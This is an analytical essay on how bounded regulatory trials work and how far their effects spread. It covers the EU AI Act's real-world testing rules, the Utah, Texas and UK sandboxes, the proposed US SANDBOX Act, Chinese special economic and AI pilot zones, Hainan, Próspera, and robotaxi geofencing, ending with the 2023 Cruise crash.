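People in the test must give informed consent. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* describes this as a voluntary decision made after learning everything relevant to it. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the firm to delete their data, but withdrawal does not affect what the firm has already done. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the people in it.

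Consent protects people when the firm can identify the participants in advance and the test affects no one else. In recruitment, a test can also affect applicants who refuse to take part. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 60 of them agree to let the software rank them, and the employer has ten interviews to offer. If everyone had an equal chance, the 60 would get six interviews on average and the other 40 would get four. Now suppose the software presents its candidates so well that their chance rises from 10 to 12 per cent. They then get 7.2 interviews on average, which leaves 2.8 for the others, whose chance falls to 7 per cent. The test makes the 40 people who refused worse off, and Article 60 gives them no say in it.

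The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is the most useful of the conditions for containing harm, because it applies to the effect itself. It works well for a credit score that a bank can recalculate before refusing a loan, but less well once a family has lost a house because the loan was refused. The condition assumes that a person can check the system's output before it takes effect, or that its consequences can be undone later, and neither is possible when an AI system brakes a car at the wrong moment.

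The legislators seem to have recognised this. The 2026 amendments added a separate article for vehicles, aircraft, trains and other products whose own safety laws take precedence over most of the AI Act. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems*, a country may allow real-world tests of these products if it adopts a framework and notifies the Commission. The framework must include the time limit, consent, oversight and several other conditions from Article 60, but not the one on reversibility. Article 60a relies instead on a general duty to ensure a high level of protection and on the requirements of the product's own safety law. Dropping the reversibility condition was realistic, since no test on a public road could meet it, but this leaves out the Act's strongest safeguard in the tests where a mistake is most likely to kill a passer-by.

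Data from the test may go to countries outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. If the Madrid start-up runs its software on American servers, every application it sends there needs those safeguards. The provision covers data transfers but does not mention models that have improved by learning from the data. The start-up could sell its improved model to an employer in Chicago without sending any applications abroad. A separate condition requires the firm to be established in the EU or to appoint a legal representative there, which gives authorities and injured people someone to pursue.

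The firm must report any serious incident and act at once to reduce the harm. If it cannot, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system promptly. Inspectors may arrive unannounced or check the system remotely. These safeguards depend on somebody noticing the problem before the damage is complete. An employer takes weeks to act on a ranking, which leaves time to intervene, but software that sends messages or makes payments can repeat an error thousands of times in an hour.

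The definition of a serious incident includes harm that the system causes indirectly, so it can cover people outside the test. The firm must report the incidents it identifies, but Article 60 does not require it to look for harm among people who never took part. The firm would have little reason to contact the 40 applicants who refused.

Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants either. The test plan has to state the population, so an authority could insist on a small number, but a firm could lawfully propose a test on a million people if it could obtain their consent. The article's conditions apply only to high-risk systems. A general-purpose agent that books travel or writes code is not on the high-risk list, so its maker can offer a trial version to the public without meeting those conditions. The Act separately exempts research before release, but that exemption does not cover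 real-world tests of high-risk systems.

### Few sandboxes are open yet

Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, on its own or jointly with others. The deadline is now 2 August 2027. By August 2025 only Spain had one in operation, according to Ahern's count. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not announced any plans.

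Marcelin reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The trial helped AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, write the guidelines on complying with the Act that it published in December 2025. Any firm can use these guidelines, so the trial has already had the kind of effect outside the sandbox that its founders wanted. The guidelines mostly help firms prepare for rules that do not yet apply to them, and nobody can tell whether they will lead to safer products until inspectors begin enforcing those rules.

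Germany started with a simulation. Its network regulator, the Hessian digital ministry and the federal data-protection commissioner began rehearsing sandbox procedures in May 2025 and published their final report in March 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). A rehearsal poses little risk to the public and shows whether forms and responsibilities make sense, but not how people react to a system that affects their lives.

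Marcelin also reports concerns that some authorities will have more staff and money than others, and that firms will choose the least demanding sandbox. The November rules try to prevent this with common selection criteria and templates, though these cannot give a small authority more staff. The rules aim for consistency partly because the results of one country's sandbox are to be recognised in all the others.

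The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, is allowed to open its own sandbox but has not yet done so. The sandbox would accept systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. CMS, a law firm, described a plan for the sandbox to run from 2028, but the final law does not require it or set a date. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority, although most eligible systems probably belong to very large companies, whose products could spread furthest.

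### Utah and Texas waive the rule itself

American states offer firms more than protection from fines. Under Utah's law, the state's AI office can agree to give a participant time to correct a violation before any penalty, reduce the penalty, or set terms for the particular case. Doctronic's waiver is one of the most generous forms of relief.

The EU's conditions for real-world tests are useful for judging that trial, even though they do not apply in Utah. The trial would do well on consent, because Doctronic's patients know they are dealing with an AI and agree to it. Its first term is 12 months, which equals the EU maximum once the extension is included. It would do worse on reversibility, and worse still as the trial progressed.

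When doctors checked each renewal in advance, they could easily discard a wrong one, but once they check afterwards, the patient may already have taken the first tablets. In the last stage, they review only a sample of 5 to 10 per cent. If the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and one is dangerous, there is a 90 to 95 per cent chance that the trial's doctors will not review it, though the pharmacist or the patient may still notice the error.

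Utah has a good reason for loosening its checks in stages. If doctors checked every prescription, they would cost as much as doctors who write them, and the state would never learn whether the software can work without them. The staged checks are meant to gather evidence before the state loosens control. The European condition is safer for participants but, read strictly, would rule out the last stage, which most resembles ordinary use.

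Texas created a broader sandbox, run by its Department of Information Resources, under the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A participant may test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require, and the department can extend the period for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor any state agency may punish the participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived.

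The state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, so a participant still may not develop a system to encourage suicide or crime, to discriminate unlawfully or to produce child sexual abuse material. Applicants must assess the system's effects on consumers, privacy and public safety and explain how they would reduce any harm. Participants then report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from consumers and others affected.

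Texas initially allows 36 months, three times as long as Utah. The law sets no fixed limit on the number of users, so a popular product could reach much of the state's population before that period ends. Canada's crypto platforms grew in the same way, but Texas at least sets an end date in advance.

### The proposed federal SANDBOX Act

A state cannot waive federal law, so Doctronic depends on the FDA's restraint. Under the SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified for its AI product. The agency responsible for each regulation would have 90 days to decide, and failure to respond would count as consent. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency.

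A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in all. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers' finances and how they planned to limit them. The office would report to Congress on the waivers so that Congress could consider repealing rules that had proved unnecessary.

Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI hold American companies back in competing with China, and that companies would remain accountable under the terms of their waivers. The US Chamber of Commerce supports the bill. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that it would weaken basic protections and turn Americans into test subjects for products that nobody has shown to be safe.

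The defenders have a point about old rules. The rule that a licensed person must sign a prescription was written without software in mind, and a supervised trial is a better way than lobbying to find out whether it still makes sense. But the bill's terms go well beyond what a trial needs. The FCA normally expects to learn enough in about six months. After ten years, a popular product will have customers, competitors and political supporters, all of whom will oppose the return of the old rule. The power to overrule an agency is also hard to justify as a way of learning, because it takes the decision away from the officials who know most about the risk.

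A federal waiver would apply throughout the country. The bill's 90-day rule favours the applicant, much as tacit approval does under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. But a firm in Europe must then meet the Act's detailed conditions, while the bill leaves most such conditions to the terms of each waiver. The bill would not lift state law, so a company in Doctronic's position would still need an agreement with Utah.

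### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. It is closer to the EU's model than to Utah's. Participants work through a difficult regulatory question with the MHRA, health-service staff and the bodies that certify devices, but they receive no exemption from device law. Much of the work takes place in simulations or with past data, where a wrong answer cannot reach a patient.

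The pilot examined three problems that device rules written for stable products handle poorly. Language models make up plausible statements, clinicians may not be able to tell why a tool reached its conclusion, and a tool's performance can change after a hospital installs it. One product in the pilot, SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from official medical guidance. Another, from the company Newton's Tree, monitors other AI tools in hospitals for signs that their accuracy is falling.

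The work on monitoring matters most for the design of trials. If a tool's accuracy depends on a particular hospital's scanners, patients and habits, a successful test in Leeds is weak evidence that the tool will work in Cardiff, and a regulator needs to keep measuring after the test ends. The other schemes monitor mostly during trials. The MHRA has said that lessons from the Airlock will inform its wider reform of the rules for AI in healthcare, which would make those lessons binding on firms that never took part.

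### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Rule relaxed | Duration | Cap on users | Territorial limit | Duty to watch for effects outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandbox | None, but no fines for participants that follow the plan and guidance | Suited to the project; the authority can extend it | None in the Act; the plan may set one | The authority's country, or several for joint sandboxes | Authorities report incidents each year; no general duty on firms to search for outside effects |
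| EU real-world test | The system need not yet meet the high-risk requirements | Six months, plus six on notice | None; the plan must state the population | The area stated in the plan | Report serious incidents that the firm identifies |
| Utah (Doctronic) | Named state rules on licensing and telehealth | Twelve months, with extension on request | None at the final stage | Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah | Report complaints and bad outcomes the company hears of |
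| Texas | State rules that the programme waives, but not the AI law's own prohibitions | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | None fixed by law | Texas | Quarterly reports, including feedback from people affected |
| SANDBOX Act (as introduced) | Federal regulations chosen case by case | Two years, renewable to ten | None fixed in the bill | None within the United States | Depends largely on the terms of the waiver |
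| UK AI Airlock | None | Set for each group of products | Depends on the test; simulations need no patients | UK | Ordinary safety reporting for medical devices |

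## Special economic zones: how far their effects spread

A special economic zone often has a physical boundary, such as a fence, a coastline or a row of customs posts, whereas the AI schemes in Utah, Texas and the EU mostly define their territory in a document. In a typical export zone, a firm imports machinery and materials duty-free and uses them to make goods for export. If it sells the goods to the rest of the country instead, customs officers at the zone's exit collect the duty that any other import would owe. Without that check, a shop across the road could stock duty-free televisions, and the tax break would soon reach the whole country.

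Other benefits depend on a firm's address, so they need no checkpoint. Chinese zones offered foreign, exporting and high-technology firms cheap land and a corporate income tax rate of 15 to 24 per cent, when the normal rate was 33 per cent (Lu, Wang and Zhu, *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, 2019). Such a firm with a profit of 1 million yuan could save up to 180,000 yuan a year in tax by moving into a zone, even if it did nothing new there.

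### Why governments try reforms in zones first

A zone lets a government try a reform that the whole country would not yet accept. When China began its first four zones in 1979, private business and foreign ownership went against decades of socialist policy. Lu and colleagues point out that the rules elsewhere stayed largely the same, so the reforms created few losers and met less resistance. The Communist Party also promised investors that it would protect private property, at least inside the zones.

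The authorities fenced the Shenzhen zone off from the rest of Guangdong province with a barrier more than 80 kilometres long, and mainland residents needed a permit to enter. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a plot of land, although the constitution still prohibited such transfers. The national legislature amended the constitution the following April to allow them throughout China. The fence controlled the movement of people and goods, but the land market spread beyond the zone because the national government chose to adopt it. The government abolished the internal border in 2018.

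China repeated this method, testing free-market policies in certain areas and extending those that worked (The New York Times, *China Sells the World on Its Duty-Free Island*, 2026). But Shenzhen is weak evidence about zones in general, because few of them border a city as rich as Hong Kong. Researchers have also written mostly about the successes, a bias that the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) set out to correct.

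### Whether zones create activity or move it

A zone can fill up with factories without making the country richer if those factories would otherwise have opened elsewhere in the country. To tell whether this has happened, economists also have to look at activity outside the zone.

China opened its zones in waves, so *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) could compare municipalities that created one early with those that did so later. Foreign investment rose without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019) separates the investment a zone creates from the investment it diverts from neighbouring municipalities. A municipality's own zone raised its foreign direct investment per head by 112 per cent on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities reduced it by 33 per cent.

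Wang concludes that the zones created more investment than they moved. This is plausible, but comparing 112 with 33 does not show it, because one zone can draw investment from several neighbours. If a zone took $33 per head from each of four neighbours of the same size, their combined loss of $132 would exceed the zone's gain. The loss per zone is smaller if several zones together caused each neighbour's loss. Wang also found that later zones caused more distortion and raised wages less, probably because investors by then could choose among many similar places.

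Lu and colleagues studied much smaller areas, villages averaging about 4 square kilometres. They matched more than 3 million manufacturing firms from the 2004 and 2008 economic censuses to their villages, then compared villages inside new provincial zones with villages outside, before and after the zones opened in 2006. After two years, the zones had raised capital by 78 per cent, employment by 41 per cent, output by 64 per cent and the number of firms by 34 per cent. The paper's own figures of 58, 35, 49 and 29 per cent are differences in natural logarithms, which understate large increases.

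Lu and colleagues checked whether firms had simply moved across the boundary by comparing the areas within a kilometre of it on either side. Each move would add a firm to one side and remove one from the other, so widespread relocation would make the gap between the two sides unusually wide. The gap in employment was somewhat wider there than in the main comparison, but the gap in the number of firms was slightly narrower.

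In counties with a zone, villages outside it gained about 12 per cent in output, 7 per cent in jobs and 5 per cent in the number of firms, with no significant change in capital, productivity or wages. Lu and colleagues also repeated the main comparison without villages within 2 kilometres of a zone, and eventually without those within 20. The results hardly changed, so the spillover onto nearby villages was small.

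Most of the growth inside the zones came from firms opening and closing rather than from existing firms expanding. Wang cautions that some of the new firms might have opened elsewhere. If an investor picks a zone in Sichuan over an ordinary site in Hunan, the loss falls on Hunan, hundreds of kilometres away, and a comparison of neighbouring villages cannot detect it. Lu and colleagues estimate that the programme brought $22.6 billion in profits, wages and rents over three years and cost $7 billion in tax, a net gain of $15.6 billion. That estimate is too high to the extent that the zones took investment from distant places.

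Two years may also be too short to see the full spillover. In *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2013) followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and found that a zone approved by the central government was associated with about 20 per cent higher GDP, though not with permanently faster growth. In a later version, which Lu and colleagues cite, cities near these zones also benefited, and the benefit grew over the first ten years. Provincial zones had no significant effect on a city's GDP, but they could still have brought large gains to a few villages, since gains within a few square kilometres may barely change a city's total.

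Zones in other countries have done less well on average. The World Bank estimated economic activity in 346 zones across 22 countries from satellite measurements of light at night, because few zones publish comparable figures. Between 2007 and 2012, most zones grew about as fast as the country around them. The most successful ones grew fastest in their early years, and corporate tax breaks made little difference. The sample left out zones that never took off, so the full record is probably worse.

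Light data cannot show whether a factory is new or moved from another province. But zones that grew only as fast as their countries cannot have attracted much extra activity, whether new or relocated, at least in those five years. Areas around the more dynamic zones did benefit, though the effect fell sharply beyond 20 kilometres and had almost disappeared by 50.

Those distances make sense for factories, whose workers commute and whose local suppliers deliver by road. They are little help in predicting how far the effects of an AI service will spread, because people can use it over the internet from anywhere.

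### Hainan's separate barriers for goods and information

Hainan, an island province in southern China, has been a special economic zone for decades. On 18 December 2025, China began to run the whole island under separate customs rules. Officials call the island's boundary with the rest of the world the "first line" and its boundary with the mainland the "second line". According to Xinhua's *Hainan FTP launches special customs clearance* (2025), eight ports serve the first line and ten serve the second.

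Tariff-free treatment in Hainan now covers about 74 per cent of product categories, up from 21 per cent, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Hainan free trade port established to attract foreign businesses to China*. Standard customs rules apply when goods continue to the mainland, with one large exception. A product escapes the import tariff if processing on the island has added at least 30 per cent to its value, according to Xinhua's *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026). A manufacturer would roughly have to turn 100 yuan of imported rubber into goods worth 130 yuan. This threshold prevents traders from avoiding the tariff by shipping unprocessed foreign goods through Hainan to the mainland.

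The second line checks goods that entered under the special rules and have not completed customs formalities, along with products made from them. People, their belongings and ordinary domestic goods cross as before, under the port office's notice, *关于海南自由贸易港“二线口岸”启动运行的公告* (海南省口岸办公室, 2025). This keeps the line fast. When the system opened, People's Daily reported that a lorry at the main freight terminal in Haikou, the provincial capital, spent about one minute in the security lane and less than two in the customs lane.

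Under Haikou Customs' *海南自由贸易港执行例外措施进口货物管理规定* (2025), customs waives the usual import licence for a few goods, but only if the buyer is on an approved list and uses them in its own production in Hainan. The buyer may not resell the goods to the mainland or pass them to another firm on the island.

By 30 September 2026, firms had imported 4.29 billion yuan (about $640 million) of goods at zero tariff and sold 910 million yuan of processed goods within China tariff-free, according to Xinhua's *Hainan FTP brings more opportunities for businesses* (2026). New company registrations rose by 61 per cent. These official figures do not distinguish new activity from activity that moved. Two of the companies that Xinhua presents as successes moved existing operations to Hainan. Zijin Mining transferred its overseas operations centre in February, and a start-up that helps Chinese firms sell abroad moved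 its entire team in October.

Customs officers cannot inspect what people in Hainan read online, so China blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system, the Great Firewall. In 2018 the provincial government published a plan to let foreign visitors use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in some areas of Hainan. The plan attracted criticism online, and a day later the government took the document down (Global Voices, *Freedom segregated*, 2018).

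The newer scheme, Global Connect, grants access to individual people rather than to everyone in an area. Employees of companies registered in Hainan can apply if they have a 5G contract with a state-run carrier and name their employer. Approval can take up to five months, and some sites stay blocked afterwards, according to AsiaNews' *Hainan free port, a trial around the Great Firewall of China*. A check of a few minutes is enough for a lorry because the authorities carry it out as the lorry leaves. They can't do the same when an employee reads a foreign news story and repeats it to someone on the mainland, so they have to be selective about who gets access.

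A company sending important data or large volumes of personal information out of China must normally pass a security assessment, obtain a certificate or sign a standard contract with the recipient. Since March 2024, free trade zones have been able to publish "negative lists" of data that still needs one of these procedures. Unlisted data in the same industries can leave more easily, as Huld explains in *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs*. Hainan's list covers deep-sea industries, aviation, agriculture, tourism and duty-free retail. The province published it without implementing rules, so companies had to rely on official explanations and national law.

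These lists work only if companies classify their data honestly and apply the lists only within the zone. A hotel group could try to copy guest records from its mainland branches to an office in Haikou and then send them abroad. The records would never pass through a port, so only an inspector with access to the company's systems could discover the transfer. Shanghai's Lingang zone can withdraw the privilege from a firm that relocates or is penalized, but this stops only future exports.

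### Próspera and the patients who fly home

Visitors who receive medical treatment in a special economic zone carry any lasting effects home with them. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, opened in 2020 under a law that allowed such zones to write most of their own civil and commercial rules. Honduran criminal law still applies there. A company in a regulated field such as medicine can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country or propose its own, and it must carry liability insurance.

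The American company Minicircle used this freedom to offer an experimental gene therapy for about $25,000. The injection contains small rings of DNA with the gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, so that the customer's cells produce more of it. Minicircle markets the treatment as a way to slow ageing. When the first paying customers arrived, the FDA had not approved it and no large controlled trial had shown that it worked. One customer, the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, publicised his treatment to a large online audience.

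Customers go home with the new DNA in their cells, and nobody can recall it as a manufacturer can recall a faulty pacemaker. If a side effect appears in Ohio a year later, an American doctor has to treat it, perhaps without knowing what the patient received. The clinic on Roatán may never hear about it, which would make the therapy look safer than it is. Utah has a similar problem when a Doctronic patient moves to Idaho, but that patient can stop taking the tablets. The physical risk stays with the people who chose the treatment, because they cannot pass the gene on by contact.

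The financial risk extends much further, because Honduras has found it hard to end the experiment. Its Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022. The company behind Próspera then brought an international arbitration claim for about $10.8 billion, close to a third of the country's annual output, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed its investors 50 years of legal stability. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional, but Próspera kept operating. The tribunal decided in February 2025 that the company did not have to go through the Honduran courts first.

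If Honduras loses, taxpayers who have never been to Próspera will pay for it. Utah ran less of this risk because it kept the right to end its trial at any time.

### What zones might change for AI

The negative list for Beijing's free trade zone, in force since August 2024, includes some types of AI training data, and companies in the zone can send other training data abroad without the usual procedures, as Huld describes. The trial relaxes the rules on data transfers but does not change what an AI system may do. If the authorities later add a type of data to the list, they can restrict new exports but cannot undo the training of foreign models that have already used it.

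Proposals in the United States would go further. In March 2023, while campaigning for president, Donald Trump proposed up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. A coalition with links to Próspera later lobbied for a law to exempt such cities from some federal approvals. *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that the coalition's members wanted to allow new nuclear reactors, faster construction, and trials of anti-ageing treatments without the FDA's permission. AI rules were not the main target, partly because few federal laws deal specifically with AI.

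An exemption from medical rules could still matter a great deal for AI. In a city outside the FDA's supervision, a clinic could let software diagnose patients and treat them with unapproved drugs. Americans could go there as they go to Roatán, but without a passport. Their doctors at home would again have to deal with any complications. If the city also let the software's maker serve patients online, patients would not have to travel, though their own state's law might prohibit the online service.

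Many places that governments promote as AI zones do not test AI rules. The UK's AI Growth Zones offer data centres faster planning decisions and help with electricity connections. The government announced the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. The US Department of Energy selected four federal sites for data centres in July 2025, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, largely because they have land and access to power. A model trained at one of these sites gets no exemption from the rules on AI. Officials can learn from the sites how fast a data centre can be connected and how it affects local electricity bills, but not whether a rule on AI is too strict.

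## Pilot cities and trials confined to an area

Most pilot cities have no fence like the one that once surrounded Shenzhen's zone. A local government applies the trial policy while its neighbours keep their existing policies, and people and goods move freely between them. Trials of self-driving taxis have a more exact boundary, because software keeps the cars on streets the operator has mapped.

### From local trial to national policy

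China has made local trials a routine part of government. Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, describes a process that gives local officials room to try new policies but leaves ultimate control with the central government. His example is the reform of state-owned companies after 1978, in which reformers used a series of trials to overcome opposition from powerful groups.

A trial usually begins when a central ministry approves an idea, often one that a city has already tried, and publishes general guidelines. The participating cities or counties write their own plans and carry out the policy. If the ministry likes the results, it promotes some of these places as models and then extends the policy to the whole country. Officials call this moving "from point to surface". Carbon trading took this route, with a trial in five cities and two provinces from 2011 and a national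 scheme in 2021. When a policy disappoints, ministries usually stop adding places rather than cancel it, so failures attract less notice than successes.

Policy ideas also spread from city to city before the central government takes them up. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of new policy ideas started locally. Two-thirds of those reached several other prefectures (cities with their surrounding counties) within three years, and nearly a quarter became national pilots or directives. Adoption depended on politicians' careers as well as a policy's merits. It fell by about 40 per cent as soon as the politician who had created the policy left office, and cities whose leaders were competing for promotion learned less from each other.

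China's central government has tightened its control since 2013. Local governments became twice as likely to copy its directives word for word, and officials no longer improved their chances of promotion by inventing policies. Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* adds a step to Heilmann's model for this period: the central government first publishes a document on a reform, and local governments then work out policies in that direction and report back. If every city tries nearly the same thing, the central government learns less about the alternatives.

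### Why policies did better in trials than nationally

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) examined how reliable the lessons from such trials are. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The trials lasted 2.25 years on average, and 54 per cent led to a national policy.

China's planning commission says trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. In 81 per cent of the trials, however, the sites were richer than the places left out, compared with about half if ministries had chosen at random. Political careers account for nearly half of this bias. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial had a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion, so ambitious ones volunteered. Ministers also favoured places they knew. When a former provincial official became a minister,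 the ministry assigned that province 29 per cent more trials.

Local officials made a special effort to make the trials succeed. Counties in a trial spent about 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, such as farming or education. When a policy went national, the counties outside the trial made no such increase.

The central government does not seem to have fully accounted for these advantages, or even for luck. A county's income from land sales depends partly on its terrain and on national interest rates, which are unrelated to the quality of the policy being tested. When these factors doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

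Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than in the trial. If a policy raised growth by 1 percentage point at the trial sites, other places could expect about a quarter of a point. The exact figure is uncertain, because many things affect growth and a ministry that picks the policies with the best trial results will also pick some that were merely lucky. But the evidence that effects were smaller outside the trial is convincing, because the trial sites were richer and had extra spending, both of which would improve the trial results. Wang and Yang (2025) keep the findings on site selection, extra effort and the central government's failure to correct for them in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

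One reform put counties directly under their provincial governments and gave them more control over their budgets. The early rounds mostly covered richer counties, which benefited. Later rounds added poorer counties, whose economies did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide, and the government ended the trial in 2015 without extending the reform. If it had decided after the first round, as it did with carbon trading, it would have seen mainly the gains. Repeating a trial in less favourable places is slow, but it is the best protection against judging a reform by its results in favourable ones.

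Wang and Yang did not test whether China would have done better without trials. A biased trial can still stop a disastrous policy, and 46 per cent of the policies were never adopted nationally.

### China's AI pilot zones

For its AI pilots, the government deliberately chose cities that were already strong in AI. The *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, required an applicant city to have universities or institutes doing advanced AI research, good data and computing infrastructure, and its own AI budget. Its core AI industry had to exceed 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and related industries 20 billion. The city sent a plan to the ministry through its provincial government, and a panel of experts reviewed it.

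The ministry wanted about 20 zones by 2023 and had approved 18 by the end of 2021, in 17 cities and one county. The zones may demonstrate AI in fields such as medicine, transport and farming, and try new policies on public data, intellectual property, security and taxes. They are also supposed to run long-term social experiments on how AI changes behaviour, jobs and incomes. The ministry collects annual reports and recommends successful measures to the rest of the country.

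The guidelines do not name any law that a zone may set aside, so a city that wants to relax a national rule presumably needs separate permission. They also do not cap the number of users or confine products to the city, so a company in Hangzhou can develop software with the zone's support and sell it throughout China. The zones therefore resemble a programme for industrial growth more than a bounded test. The ministry's revised *Guidelines* (2020) moved them further in that direction by prioritising research problems and the commercial use of AI.

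Researchers have looked for effects outside the zones, with mixed success. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 30 provinces from 2013 to 2022 in *How Does the Construction of New Generation of National AI Innovative Development*. They found that the zones reduced carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 6.9 per cent on average, and that the effect spread to neighbouring provinces.

Zhejiang, a province of about 65 million people, counts as having the policy because Hangzhou and the county of Deqing do, so provincial data are too coarse to show whether an effect stayed in Hangzhou or spread to the next city. Provinces with strong AI industries may have been moving away from heavy industry anyway. If neighbouring provinces did benefit, they were a poor comparison group for the 6.9 per cent estimate.

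Distance may not be the right measure of spillover from a pilot zone. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Research on the Supply Chain Spillover Effect of Artificial Intelligence*, followed the suppliers of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and found that suppliers produced more digital innovations when their customers were in an AI pilot zone. A supplier can be a thousand kilometres from its customer. However, the study covers only listed companies and their partners, and large customers in the leading AI cities might have demanded better technology even without the zones.

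A pilot programme can harm neighbouring cities as well as help them. *How digital infrastructure supports emerging forms of urban digital tourism in China* examined an earlier programme that improved broadband in selected cities. New kinds of tourism grew in cities 50 to 100 kilometres from a pilot city but suffered in those 150 to 200 kilometres away, apparently because the pilot city drew business away. When an effect changes direction with distance, the pattern can easily result from how researchers divide the map.

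### How a geofence confines a robotaxi

Robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are a clear example of an AI trial confined to an area. Before starting a service, a company usually drives the streets repeatedly to make a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car works out where it is by comparing this map with what its sensors detect. A geofence, a technical limit on where a machine or service can work, keeps the cars inside the mapped area, so passengers cannot book rides beyond it.

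A trial permit can limit much more than the area. In June 2022, California allowed Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Cruise could use up to 30 cars on certain streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

A geofence is more reliable than the territorial limit in Utah's prescription trial, where a patient can carry the tablets into another state. But it confines only the car, and unlike the passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists have not chosen to take part. A company can also extend the area by changing its software once the regulator agrees.

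The company also has staff who monitor the cars remotely. When a car cannot interpret a scene, such as a lane blocked by a removal van, it sends images to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car normally keeps steering and braking itself, because a connection delay would make driving by remote control dangerous.

These workers may be far outside the geofence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, told US senators in February 2026 that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines. It had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Since December 2023, China's transport ministry has required at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The Chinese rule leaves far more people available when many cars need help at once, but the jobs differ, so the ratios do not show which fleet is safer.

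### Permits in Wuhan and California

Wuhan is one of the 18 AI pilot zones and was one of the first two Chinese cities to permit commercial rides with no driver in the car. Companies there started with a safety driver at the wheel and had to show good results before removing the driver. In August 2022 the technology company Baidu received permission to run five driverless cars in a 13-square-kilometre district from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. By 2024 it had more than 400 cars in the city, and its service area had grown to about 3,000 square kilometres.

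By then the trial was affecting people who had never used it. Wuhan's taxi drivers complained that Baidu was taking their customers with subsidised fares of 4 to 16 yuan for trips that normally cost 18 to 30. The geofence kept the cars in Wuhan but did not protect drivers on the same streets from the cheaper competition.

California divides the approval of self-driving cars between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for general use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. A suspension is easy to enforce because the company owns the cars, and they return to its depots to recharge.

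Wuhan's city government has much more say. It helps decide where the cars may go and also wants the industry to succeed, the same conflict of interest that Wang and Yang found in other Chinese trials. In San Francisco, by contrast, city officials objected in 2023 that driverless cars were blocking fire engines and buses, but the state commission voted three to one on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week later, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

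### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Without an order from any remote worker, the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

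The geofence worked as designed, and the physical harm was confined to one street. But Cruise's cars in Phoenix, Austin and Houston ran the same software and would have made the same mistake. In November the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise had met the department the day after the crash, but officials said they had neither seen nor heard about the dragging there. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

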